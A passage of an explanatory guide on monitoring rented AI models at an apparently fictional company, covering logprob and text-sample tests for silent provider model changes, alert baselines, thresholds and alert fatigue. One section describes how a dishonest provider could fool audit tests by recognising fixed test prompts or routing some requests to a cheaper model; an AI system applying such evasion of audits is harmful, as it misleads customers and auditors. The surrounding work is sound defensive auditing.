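There is very little public evidence of hyperparameter tampering in real incidents. The Grok cases concern prompts, and the learning-rate example at Brackwater is invented. The closest reported case involves a model file rather than a hyperparameter. Maruseac says in the OpenSSF interview that interns have sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a partly trained model. When training resumed from it, the finished model was less accurate. Maruseac gives no names or dates.

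The lack of reports doesn't show that such tampering is rare. Thousands of people can see the effects of a bad system prompt within minutes, while a bad learning rate produces a weaker model, which engineers could easily blame on a mistake or poor data. Companies also have little reason to publish details of a failed training run.

Brackwater therefore focuses mostly on prompts and model files. It still compares the training settings each month, because the check takes almost no effort and also catches typos, which are probably a more common cause of a wrong learning rate than sabotage.

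## Can a customer tell when a provider has changed the model?

Brackwater can compare its own settings with an approved list every minute, but it can't do this for the rented model behind its chatbot. The provider controls that model's weights, filters and servers, and doesn't share its log of changes to them. If the provider swapped the model for a cheaper one overnight, Brackwater's logs could still show the same model name, and the only difference would be in the answers.

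*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine use versioned model names, and seven publish safety results with numbers. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one the company tested.

Answers also vary when the model hasn't changed. At most temperatures, the model picks tokens partly at random. Even at temperature zero, small differences remain because providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of each batch slightly affects the calculation. Requests may also run on different kinds of chip. Brackwater therefore has to distinguish a lasting shift from this variation.

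### Tracking log probabilities

Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A *log probability*, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives −0.69, and 1% gives −4.61. Some services return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer.

Logprobs reveal small changes that are hard to detect from the text alone. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 80%, its logprob immediately drops from −0.11 to −0.22, but the model still usually picks that token, so a customer who sees only text would need many answers to notice the change.

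Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a cheap test on this. They send the letter "x", ask for one token back and record the logprobs. They repeat the request because logprobs fluctuate a little too, and then compare two sets of samples:

1. For each token, they average its logprob in each set.
2. They take the absolute difference between the two averages.
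3. They average these differences over all the tokens to get a score, *S*.

With *n* tokens, and averages *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for token *i*, this is *S* = (1/*n*) × Σ|*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

Noise alone makes *S* larger than zero, so the researchers use a *permutation test* to see how large it gets by chance. They mix the two sets, then repeatedly split the mixture at random and recalculate *S*. If only 1% of the random splits give a score as high as the real one, noise is an unlikely explanation for it.

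To measure how small a change the test could detect, they built a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models, which have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions have had extra training, some have lost part of their weights, and others have had random noise added to them. The changes range from tiny to severe.

| Method | Overall accuracy (AUC) | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
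| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of text (Model Equality Testing) | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It scored higher overall than the algebra questions, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not be more accurate. It does cost far less.

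All three methods had difficulty detecting *LoRA*, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the combined weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers then tracked 189 live services from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, which customers might expect to stay the same. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes are unconfirmed, so some could be false alarms.

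### An hourly check at Brackwater

Suppose Brackwater's provider returns logprobs. Every hour a program sends four fixed prompts directly to the model, without the chatbot's system prompt, so edits to that prompt can't affect the result. Just after the 14:00 check on Tuesday, the provider changes something. These are the average logprobs for the prompt "x", simplified to three tokens:

| Token | 24 hours before the change | 24 hours after | Difference |
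| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It" | −0.51 | −1.90 | 1.39 |
| "x" | −1.61 | −0.36 | 1.25 |
| "The" | −2.30 | −3.00 | 0.70 |

The score for this prompt is (1.39 + 1.25 + 0.70) ÷ 3 = 1.11. The other three prompts score 1.42, 0.95 and 1.28, so the average of all four is 1.19.

Brackwater takes its alert rule from the live study. It raises an alert when the score is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations (a measure of usual spread) above its recent mean. Brackwater's score normally averages 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the second limit is 0.06 + 12 × 0.02 = 0.30. The rule is strict because an hourly check has 8,760 chances a year to raise a false alarm.

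The program is also slow, because it compares the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them. Only *h* of the latest samples come from the changed model *h* hours after the change. The score is then about 1.19 × *h*/24, which passes 1.0 at the 21st check, at 11:00 on Wednesday. If Brackwater sent each prompt 24 times an hour, it could raise the alert within about an hour, for roughly $13 a year at the study's prices. It should spread the requests across the hour, since requests sent together may all reach the same server.

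Brackwater calculates the recent mean and standard deviation only from scores that are at least a day old. If it included the latest ones, rising scores would inflate the standard deviation and might then never reach the 12-deviation limit.

### Services that return only text

Many customers can't use this method because their provider doesn't return logprobs. In the 2025 study, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned them. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support them, and GPT-4.1, one of the models in the study, shuts down on 14 January 2027.

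The alternative is to compare samples of text from two dates. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the approach that most later work builds on. Its best test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same day, Monday or Friday, match at 20 of 50 positions on average, but a Monday answer and a Friday answer match at only 15. The score is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10, and it would be close to zero if nothing had changed. A permutation test can again show whether noise could explain the result.

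Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The changes included quantising the model and adding a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that marks text as AI-written. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than $1.

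Later methods compare other features of the text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses simple measures of language and style, while *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the meaning of the answers. The second method sends 800 very short requests per check and accumulates evidence across checks. It detected a new model version, a quantised model and different serving software at the first check after each change, but a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 hourly checks to detect.

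*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses far fewer tokens. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At a very low temperature, even a small change in the two probabilities greatly changes how often each token appears. Suppose both tokens have a probability of 50%, and an update shifts them to 51% and 49%. At a temperature of 1, the difference is barely visible. At 0.01, the software raises both probabilities to the power 100, and the first token's share becomes 98%. A customer who used to see the two tokens equally often now sees the first almost every time.

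Border inputs can be found by sending short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This method found at least one on 78% of the 131 services tested. Hourly monitoring with five such prompts costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices and reached an AUC of 0.9 on a version of TinyChange. Comparing ordinary text samples cost $67 a year and reached an AUC of 0.88.

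They also watched 53 live services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public notice explained one of them. The hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

Border inputs need a low temperature, and some of the newest models don't allow one. GPT-6 Astra rejects custom temperatures, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only value that model accepts. For these models, Brackwater would have to compare larger samples of ordinary answers. Checking once a day instead of hourly would reduce the annual cost from the $146 in the earlier table to about $6.

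### Providers that hide a change

These tests work only if the provider treats test requests like any others. A dishonest provider could recognise the letter "x" arriving every hour and send only that request to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to avoid recognisable patterns, but the customer needs a genuine copy of the model to compare with.

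A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to prove because honest providers use different temperatures, default prompts and penalties for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that two earlier tests, when adjusted to tolerate these differences, never detected a provider that replaced 10% of answers in a 200-request check.

*API-TAIL* proposes running the advertised model on the customer's own computer to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The method adjusts for a temperature difference that affects all the answers, then counts those that are still very surprising. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In another setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution.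 A check costs less than $0.16 in requests but needs the model's weights, so it wouldn't work for a closed model.

Passing a test is weak evidence that a provider is running the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof, because the test covers only the answers in the sample. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests using *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a chip that could prove which model is running, but the provider would have to offer them.

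### What a detected change means

A high score shows that the model's output has changed, but not why or whether the answers are worse. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In one case from the logprob study, the token names changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. A safety update or an attack on the provider could produce a similar alert.

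Quality can also fall by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults:

| Fault | Began | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong configuration on one type of chip | 25 August | occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
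| A code change exposed a bug in the software that prepares programs for the chips | 25–26 August | the model sometimes failed to consider the likeliest token |

Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The routing fault grew after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it spread traffic between servers. Users had complained since early August, but these complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

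Brackwater's hourly check would probably have missed the routing fault too. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock. Four prompts an hour make 96 requests a day, so at that peak the chance of at least one reaching a wrong server on a given day would be about 16% (1 − 0.9982⁹⁶). One odd result would hardly move a daily average. But Anthropic's routing tended to keep later messages in a conversation on the same wrong server, so a few shopkeepers could have had a much worse experience than the average would show.

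In spring 2026, Anthropic's coding tool got worse although the model it used had not changed. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One of these, a new line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers, lowered the score on one test by 3%, although several weeks of earlier testing had shown no problem. Customers who called the model directly were not affected, so a check like Brackwater's would not have detected the problem.

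Brackwater therefore also asks the complete chatbot its 200 standard questions every night. If the hourly check fires but the answers are as good as before, the change may be harmless. The team still reads the provider's status page and repeats the check in another Region. A difference between Regions suggests a local fault or an update the provider is rolling out gradually.

### Pinned versions, notices and early testing

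Customers can avoid many unexpected model changes by choosing a *pinned version*, a model name that always refers to the same weights. The alternative is an *alias*, a name that the provider can point to a newer model. Google Cloud offers an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model. OpenAI moved its "chat-latest" alias to a new model in August, October and November 2026, and recommends other models for live products. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" had ten documented releases under the same name in 19 months.

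Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether the version is pinned. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a pinned version, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias unless the customer adds a date. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a pinned name fixed, but it can still change the safety filters, request routing and the software that picks tokens. If a pinned model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an update to these systems the most likely cause.

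On 25 September 2026, OpenAI also fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without changing the models' names. It advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. The fix improved results, but a company that had adjusted its prompts to work around the fault might have had to adjust them again.

The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash. According to Abraham and Bucknall, a customer who records the hash can later confirm that the service is running the same version. They found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they examined. They also found that six of the nine model makers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so Brackwater should check its contract before sending test prompts.

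Providers give more notice of a model's retirement than of smaller changes. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster change. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models. On Azure, Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version of an OpenAI model becomes the default, and customers can test it in a separate deployment as soon as it comes out.

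*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that customers write down what the model must do, test the riskiest tasks and block any new version that fails. Brackwater's rules include never asking for a password and never revealing another shop's details. When version 3.2 of its rented model comes out, the release pipeline runs the 200 questions on both versions. Version 3.1 stays in use until version 3.2 passes and two people approve the change.

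Brackwater can't stay on version 3.1 forever, because pinned models also retire. Microsoft lets Azure customers either have the model upgraded automatically at that point, which may bring in a version they haven't tested, or refuse all automatic upgrades, in which case the model stops working on its retirement date.

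## How are baselines and alert thresholds set?

Some of Brackwater's alerts are *rule alerts*, which fire on a single event that should never happen, such as a model file changing outside the release pipeline. Others are *statistical alerts*, which fire when a measurement moves too far from its baseline. Only statistical alerts need a numerical threshold.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls the two approaches policy detection and anomaly detection. Lecture slides by Beznosov (2012), *Intrusion Detection*, describe the trade-off between them. Rules for known misuse usually raise few false alarms, but they catch only misuse that somebody anticipated. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, but its alerts are harder to explain, and a patient attacker can train the system to treat an attack as normal.

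Brackwater uses rules wherever it can. For example, it checks uploads against a list of approved files instead of judging whether they are unusual. It can't do this for request volume, because customers decide how many requests they send.

### A baseline for request volume

The chatbot handles about 1,200 requests an hour at midday and six an hour at four in the morning. If Brackwater compared every hour with the average hourly count for the day, about 420, the alert would fire every lunchtime, and a thief could send 300 requests at four in the morning without triggering it. Brackwater therefore keeps a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours in the week.

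Brackwater also keeps separate baselines for each key. Temporary keys don't last long enough to build a history, so it groups them by the role that uses them. For each key or role, it measures calls, tokens and estimated cost.

Take the chatbot's token use between 07:00 and 08:00 on the last nine Tuesdays, in thousands: 160, 175, 180, 190, 200, 210, 220, 230 and 240. A program turns these into a baseline in three steps:

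1. It finds the median, which is 200.
2. It calculates how far each value is from the median: 40, 25, 20, 10, 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40.
3. It finds the median of those distances, which is 20. This is the *median absolute deviation*, or MAD.

The anomaly score for a new value is then:

score = 0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD

If the chatbot uses 500,000 tokens in that hour next Tuesday, the score is 0.6745 × (500,000 − 200,000) / 20,000, or about 10. The factor 0.6745 lets the score be read as a number of standard deviations, because the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations when data follow a bell curve.

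The more familiar method uses the mean and standard deviation, but one extreme week can distort both. If the highest of the nine values were 2 million tokens because of an undetected theft, the mean would rise to about 396,000 and the standard deviation to about 600,000. The new value of 500,000 would then be only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. The median and the MAD would not change, so the score would still be 10.

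If a key is idle at the same hour in most weeks, its MAD for that hour is zero and the formula divides by zero. Brackwater sets a minimum MAD of 5,000 tokens to prevent this. With only nine values, the MAD can also come out too low by chance, which makes every score too high. Pooling each hour with its neighbours gives a steadier estimate.

### Catching slow growth

A thief who takes a little more each day may never produce a high score in any one hour. A *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become large. Brackwater runs it on each key's daily total:

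*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is the day's anomaly score, and *k*, which Brackwater sets at 0.5, is an allowance for ordinary variation. On normal days the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. The alert fires when the sum passes 8.

In this example, a key has a median of 2 million tokens a day and a MAD of 135,000. A thief starts with 100,000 tokens a day and takes 100,000 more each day:

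| Day | Stolen tokens | Day's score | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 600,000 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 700,000 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

The alert fires on day 7. If the thief instead stayed at 300,000 tokens a day, each day would score only 1.5, which looks like normal variation, but the sum would still pass 8 on day 9.

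Brackwater has 400 keys, including those for developers, tests and internal tools. If daily scores were independent and followed a bell curve, a limit of 8 would give about one false alarm every seven weeks across all the keys. Real traffic doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, so false alarms will be more frequent.

The test fails to detect theft if the baseline rises along with it. Brackwater therefore calculates each baseline from weeks that ended at least two weeks ago and leaves out any hours later found to contain incidents.

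### Launches, new keys and long prompts

Both tests assume that the future will resemble the past, and ordinary business often breaks that assumption.

When Brackwater launches a new kind of payout, shopkeepers' questions may double for a month. The hourly score stays high all day, and the running sum passes its limit on the first day and keeps climbing. Brackwater therefore asks its product team to enter launches in a calendar, along with the expected increase in questions. The program scales the baseline by that amount and restarts the sum. The alerts stay on because a thief's requests could otherwise go unnoticed in the extra traffic.

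A new API key has no usage history to compare new requests with. If a thief has the key from the first day, the thief's usage becomes the baseline. For the first few weeks, Brackwater gives a new key the baseline of a similar key and a low spending limit.

Longer prompts can raise token use even when the number of customers hasn't changed. If an engineer adds 1,900 tokens of instructions to the system prompt, the chatbot's token use roughly doubles from one minute to the next. The number of calls stays the same, and the release pipeline has a record of the edit, so an analyst can usually resolve the alert quickly.

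Long prompts cause more trouble for alerts on latency, the time a model takes to answer. In *LatencyPrism*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that a low fixed limit triggers an alert whenever somebody sends a long text, while a high one misses real slowdowns on short texts. Their monitoring system, which Alibaba Cloud has run on thousands of chips for more than six months, predicts how long each step of an answer should take from the number of requests the chips are handling together and the length of the texts. It raises an alert only when the actual time is well above the prediction.

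Du and colleagues set the alert threshold at the average prediction error plus three standard deviations. In a test with deliberately introduced faults, this adaptive threshold caught 99.9% of the faulty cases and wrongly flagged 0.59% of the normal ones. A fixed threshold of 15% caught 99.3% and wrongly flagged none, which they attribute to the faults being easy to tell from normal behaviour. They still prefer the adaptive threshold because nobody has to choose a number for each workload. However, it needs a short warm-up on each new workload, and a fault present from the start may look normal.

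### Why most alerts are false

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate a general effect. Brackwater checks 400 keys every hour for 30 days, a total of 288,000 checks. During that month, a thief uses one of the keys for eight hours.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack hours that raise an alert | 90% | 70% |
| Normal hours that raise an alert | 0.1% | 0.001% |
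| True alerts in the month | about 7 | about 6 |
| False alerts in the month | about 288 | about 3 |
| Precision | 2.4% | 66% |

*Precision* is the share of alerts that are real incidents. The loose threshold catches 90% of attack hours and wrongly flags one normal hour in 1,000. Because there are 36,000 checks for each attack hour, it raises about 36 false alerts per attack hour, far more than the true ones. With the strict threshold, about two-thirds of alerts are real.

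If *b* is the share of checks that fall in an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

People tend to overlook the base rate, *b*. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

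Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produced a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, if the detection rate fell to 70%, the share of real alarms would be 58%. That share therefore depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. The network was hypothetical and its intrusion rate a guess, but Brackwater's example has a similar base rate and leads to the same conclusion.

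The paper also expresses doubt that even rule-based detection could achieve a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 while catching more than half of intrusions. Brackwater's approval checks may do better because the company controls how its files and settings change.

A bell curve gives a first estimate of where to put the threshold. About 0.1% of normal hours would score above 3.1, and 0.001% above 4.3. For the Tuesday-morning hour, those scores correspond to about 292,000 and 328,000 tokens. The common choice of three standard deviations would give Brackwater about 390 false alerts a month. Real traffic has more extreme hours than a bell curve would produce, so Brackwater starts at 4.3 and adjusts the threshold using its old logs.

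### How many alerts people can handle

Recent measurements show the same imbalance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite figures from one security operations centre (a team that handles alerts) that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) connects this kind of result to Axelsson's argument but notes that it comes from a single large organisation.

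Many alerts get no attention at all, although surveys disagree about how many:

- TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports an average of 4,330 alerts a day for seven staff, who investigate 37% of them.
- SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) says that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. It calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need almost 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each.
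- Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) gives a median of about 100 alerts a day. In the same survey, 28% of alerts go uninvestigated, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), and 60% of respondents said that one of these later became a serious incident.

Vendors produced or sponsored all three surveys, and those that sell alert-handling tools gain from making the problem look large. The difference between 100 and 4,330 alerts a day probably also reflects what each survey counted and which companies answered. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, Lemon (2025) also identifies false positives as the leading operational burden.

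False alerts also make people less careful with the true ones. Axelsson mentions old burglars' wisdom that the best time to get past an alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

### What an hour of delay costs

The right threshold depends on the costs of a delay and of an investigation. Prophet Security puts the median investigation at about 45 minutes. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of software that investigates alerts, found that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes per high-severity alert. At 45 minutes and an assumed $80 an hour, each investigation costs Brackwater $60.

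In the worst thefts Google reported, each hour cost the victim over $4,000. If Brackwater would otherwise learn of such a theft from a billing alert after eight hours, an alert in the first hour would save about $28,000. A $60 investigation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a real theft is above 60/28,000, or about one in 470. About one in 41 of the loose threshold's alerts is real, so even those are worth investigating.

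The loose threshold's extra alerts would cost Brackwater more than they save. If each attack hour has an independent chance of raising an alert, the loose threshold takes 1.11 hourly checks on average to catch the thief, and the strict one takes 1.43. The loose threshold is therefore about 19 minutes faster, which saves around $1,300, but its 285 extra false alerts cost about $17,000 to investigate. The loose threshold would pay for itself only if a theft cost more than about $54,000 an hour.

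The hours of a real attack aren't independent, so a thief who stays below the strict threshold at ten o'clock will probably stay below it at eleven. But such a thief can't take much. Even at midday, when the chatbot uses about 2.4 million tokens an hour, a thief could add only about 1.5 million before scoring 4.3, assuming a MAD of 240,000. At the prices assumed earlier, that costs Brackwater about $8 an hour if nearly all the added tokens are input tokens. The running sum would probably catch the thief within days. A theft like the near-$1 million case would cross almost any threshold.

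*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring all signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. At Brackwater, waiting for more evidence suits an alert about a training file better than one about an edited system prompt, because the prompt edit affects customers immediately.

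Cheaper investigations would justify a lower threshold, and many companies hope AI will reduce the cost. In Prophet Security's survey, 72% of teams using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, but 46% of those that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) simulated the costs and savings of using language models in security teams and found that most set-ups lost money. The profitable ones used very accurate models that needed little supervision, because staff otherwise spent the time they had saved checking and redoing the model's work.

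### Severity levels

Brackwater gives every alert one of four levels, which also determines who receives it:

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | an attack is almost certainly under way and doing damage | heavy use of a model that Brackwater never uses |
| High | something happened that never should, but the cause is unknown | an unapproved edit to the system prompt |
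| Medium | a measurement is far outside its baseline | an hourly token score above 4.3 |
| Low | a weak sign that may matter in combination with others | a developer's key lists the available models |

The alert level depends on the likely harm and on how unusual the event is. For example, an anomaly score of 10 on a test key with a $5 daily limit is only a low alert, while a score of 5 may deserve a high one if the key can reach every model in the account.

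Severity labels alone are a fairly poor way to decide what to read first. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five ways of ranking alerts on eight sets of data from attacks. They measured each by its AUC, in this case the chance that a true alert ranks above a false one:

| What raises an alert's rank | Average AUC |
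| --- | --- |
| High severity label | 0.72 |
| Many alerts on the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| Several different rules firing on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| A type of alert that was rare that day | 0.48 |
| Alerts that don't recur at regular intervals, over a day | 0.57 |
| All five, weighted | 0.92 |

The weights for each data set came from the other seven, so the combined score shows the method's performance on unfamiliar data. One data set had 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. An analyst who read only the top 10% of alerts would have found 43 of the true ones if they were ranked by the combined score, and about 29 if they were ranked by severity label.

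The variety of rules triggered is probably a useful signal because a harmless fault tends to trigger the same rule repeatedly, while an attack has several steps that can trigger different rules. At Brackwater, a new key, a lookup of available models and a jump in tokens might each raise a low- or medium-severity alert. If all three involve the same identity within an hour, the SIEM combines them into one high-severity alert.

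The best version cannot rank alerts in real time because it uses alerts from both before and after the one it is ranking, which means waiting about half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues allowed it to use only earlier alerts, its average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity labels. They call this drop manageable, but on these figures it removes most of the advantage over severity labels. Brackwater therefore uses the severity label at first and ranks the alert again after 30 minutes.

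Only one of the eight data sets came from a real company's network. The others used test networks with simulated users, and none involved theft of AI models. An attacker who knows the method could also leave more than an hour between steps.

### Short and long time windows

The attack on Perplexity included both a 13-minute surge and a slow search that lasted 14 hours. No single time window suits both, so Brackwater uses three:

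| Window | Alert fires when | Meant to catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | a key uses 10 times its normal tokens, and at least 200,000 | sudden surges |
| 1 hour | the anomaly score passes 4.3 | moderate theft |
| 1 day | the running sum passes 8 | slow growth |

Each additional window brings more false alarms. Checking 400 keys every five minutes means about 3.5 million checks a month, so a false alarm rate of 0.001% would produce about 35 false alerts instead of three. That is why the five-minute limit is so high. The minimum of 200,000 tokens stops the alert from firing when a nearly idle key goes from one request to ten.

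Brackwater also uses the short window to decide whether an hourly alert is urgent. If a load test ran from 10:05 to 10:15, the whole hour still looks abnormal at 11:00. The system wakes someone only if the last five minutes are high too, and otherwise leaves the alert for the next working day. A thief who works in short bursts could be quiet at that moment, so a second hourly alert on the same key within a day is always urgent.

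### Repeats and exceptions

A theft that lasts eight hours can trigger the five-minute check 96 times. Brackwater groups alerts with the same identity and rule into one case and updates the case's alert count, so an analyst sees a single item. The case moves up a level if the volume doubles, the key is used in a new Region or a different rule fires. Without those conditions, grouping could hide an attack that began with a harmless-looking alert.

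When a rule keeps firing on legitimate work, people usually add an exception. Each exception may be sensible, but people rarely remove them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of the exceptions were still in place after three years.

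Attackers can exploit some exceptions. Of those that referred to a file's name or location, 64.1% could apply to any program whose file had the right name, and an attacker can choose a name without special access. The study covers public rules, and companies may manage their private ones better or worse.

Brackwater's exception for load tests, like its exception for logging checks, depends on the sender's identity and source address. Every exception expires after 90 days unless somebody renews it, and the rule still fires if the traffic exceeds what the test should produce.

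### Hard spending caps

A spending cap limits the damage even when every alert fails, because it stops requests without waiting for a person. Brackwater's chatbot normally costs about $118 a day. If the gateway refuses requests once the day's estimated cost reaches $350, a theft costing $4,000 an hour would hit the cap in about five minutes.

A busy day can trigger the cap as well as a theft. If a fault delayed every shop's payout, the chatbot might reach its $350 limit by the afternoon and stop answering just when shopkeepers needed it. Someone could also use up the budget deliberately to shut the chatbot down. Brackwater therefore puts a much lower cap on each session and sends alerts at 50% and 80% of the daily limit, so that a person can raise the limit in time. If nobody does, the chatbot switches to prewritten answers.

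Only a limit at the provider can stop requests that bypass the gateway. Brackwater avoids asking AWS for a larger usage quota than it needs, because the excess would mostly benefit a thief.

### Testing the thresholds

Before Brackwater turns on a new rule, it runs the rule on old logs to see how often it would have fired. It sets the threshold using logs from January to August and tests it on logs from September to November. Testing on the same months would make the rule look better than it is. In the study by Uetz and colleagues, the combined ranking scored 0.97 on the data used to choose its weights and 0.92 on other data. Because redacted text expires after 30 days, Brackwater can test rules about prompt wording on at most one month of logs.

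Old logs may contain no attacks, so the team adds simulated ones to a copy. It inserts thefts of different sizes at different hours and records the smallest that the rule catches. The small thefts matter most, because obvious faults, like those in the LatencyPrism test, are little help in choosing a threshold.

The team also plants harmless events in the live systems. Once a week, at a random time, a program does one of the following:

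- It uploads an unapproved file to the training folder. The training job's own hash check keeps the file out of the fraud model.
- It changes a line in the system prompt of a test copy of the chatbot.
- It sends a burst of cheap requests with a key that exists only for this purpose.

A second program checks that the alert arrives on time and at the right level. The analysts on duty don't know when a test is coming, so the test also shows whether anybody reads the alert. They can look up whether an event was planted only after recording their first findings, because otherwise they might dismiss a real attack as a test.

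A few successful tests are only weak evidence that an alert rule is reliable. If a rule catches all 20 planted events, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Estimating false alarm rates takes far more data. A rule with no false alarms in 100,000 normal checks could still have a true rate of about three in 100,000.

### Is a 20% rise in fraud signals a good trigger?

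The UK guide gives one of the few concrete thresholds in official advice on AI security. In an example by Sotiropoulos, a 20% spike in fraud signals from a fraud-detection model triggers an incident investigation. The team isolates recent training data, finds skewed entries and returns to an earlier model. The guide doesn't give a time period or a baseline for the 20%, and whether a spike reaches the threshold depends heavily on both.

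It also depends on how many payments the model flags. If flagged payments arrive independently at an average of λ a day, the standard deviation of the daily count is √λ. A 20% rise is then 0.2 × √λ standard deviations:

| Average flagged per day | A 20% rise, in standard deviations | Chance on a normal day | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
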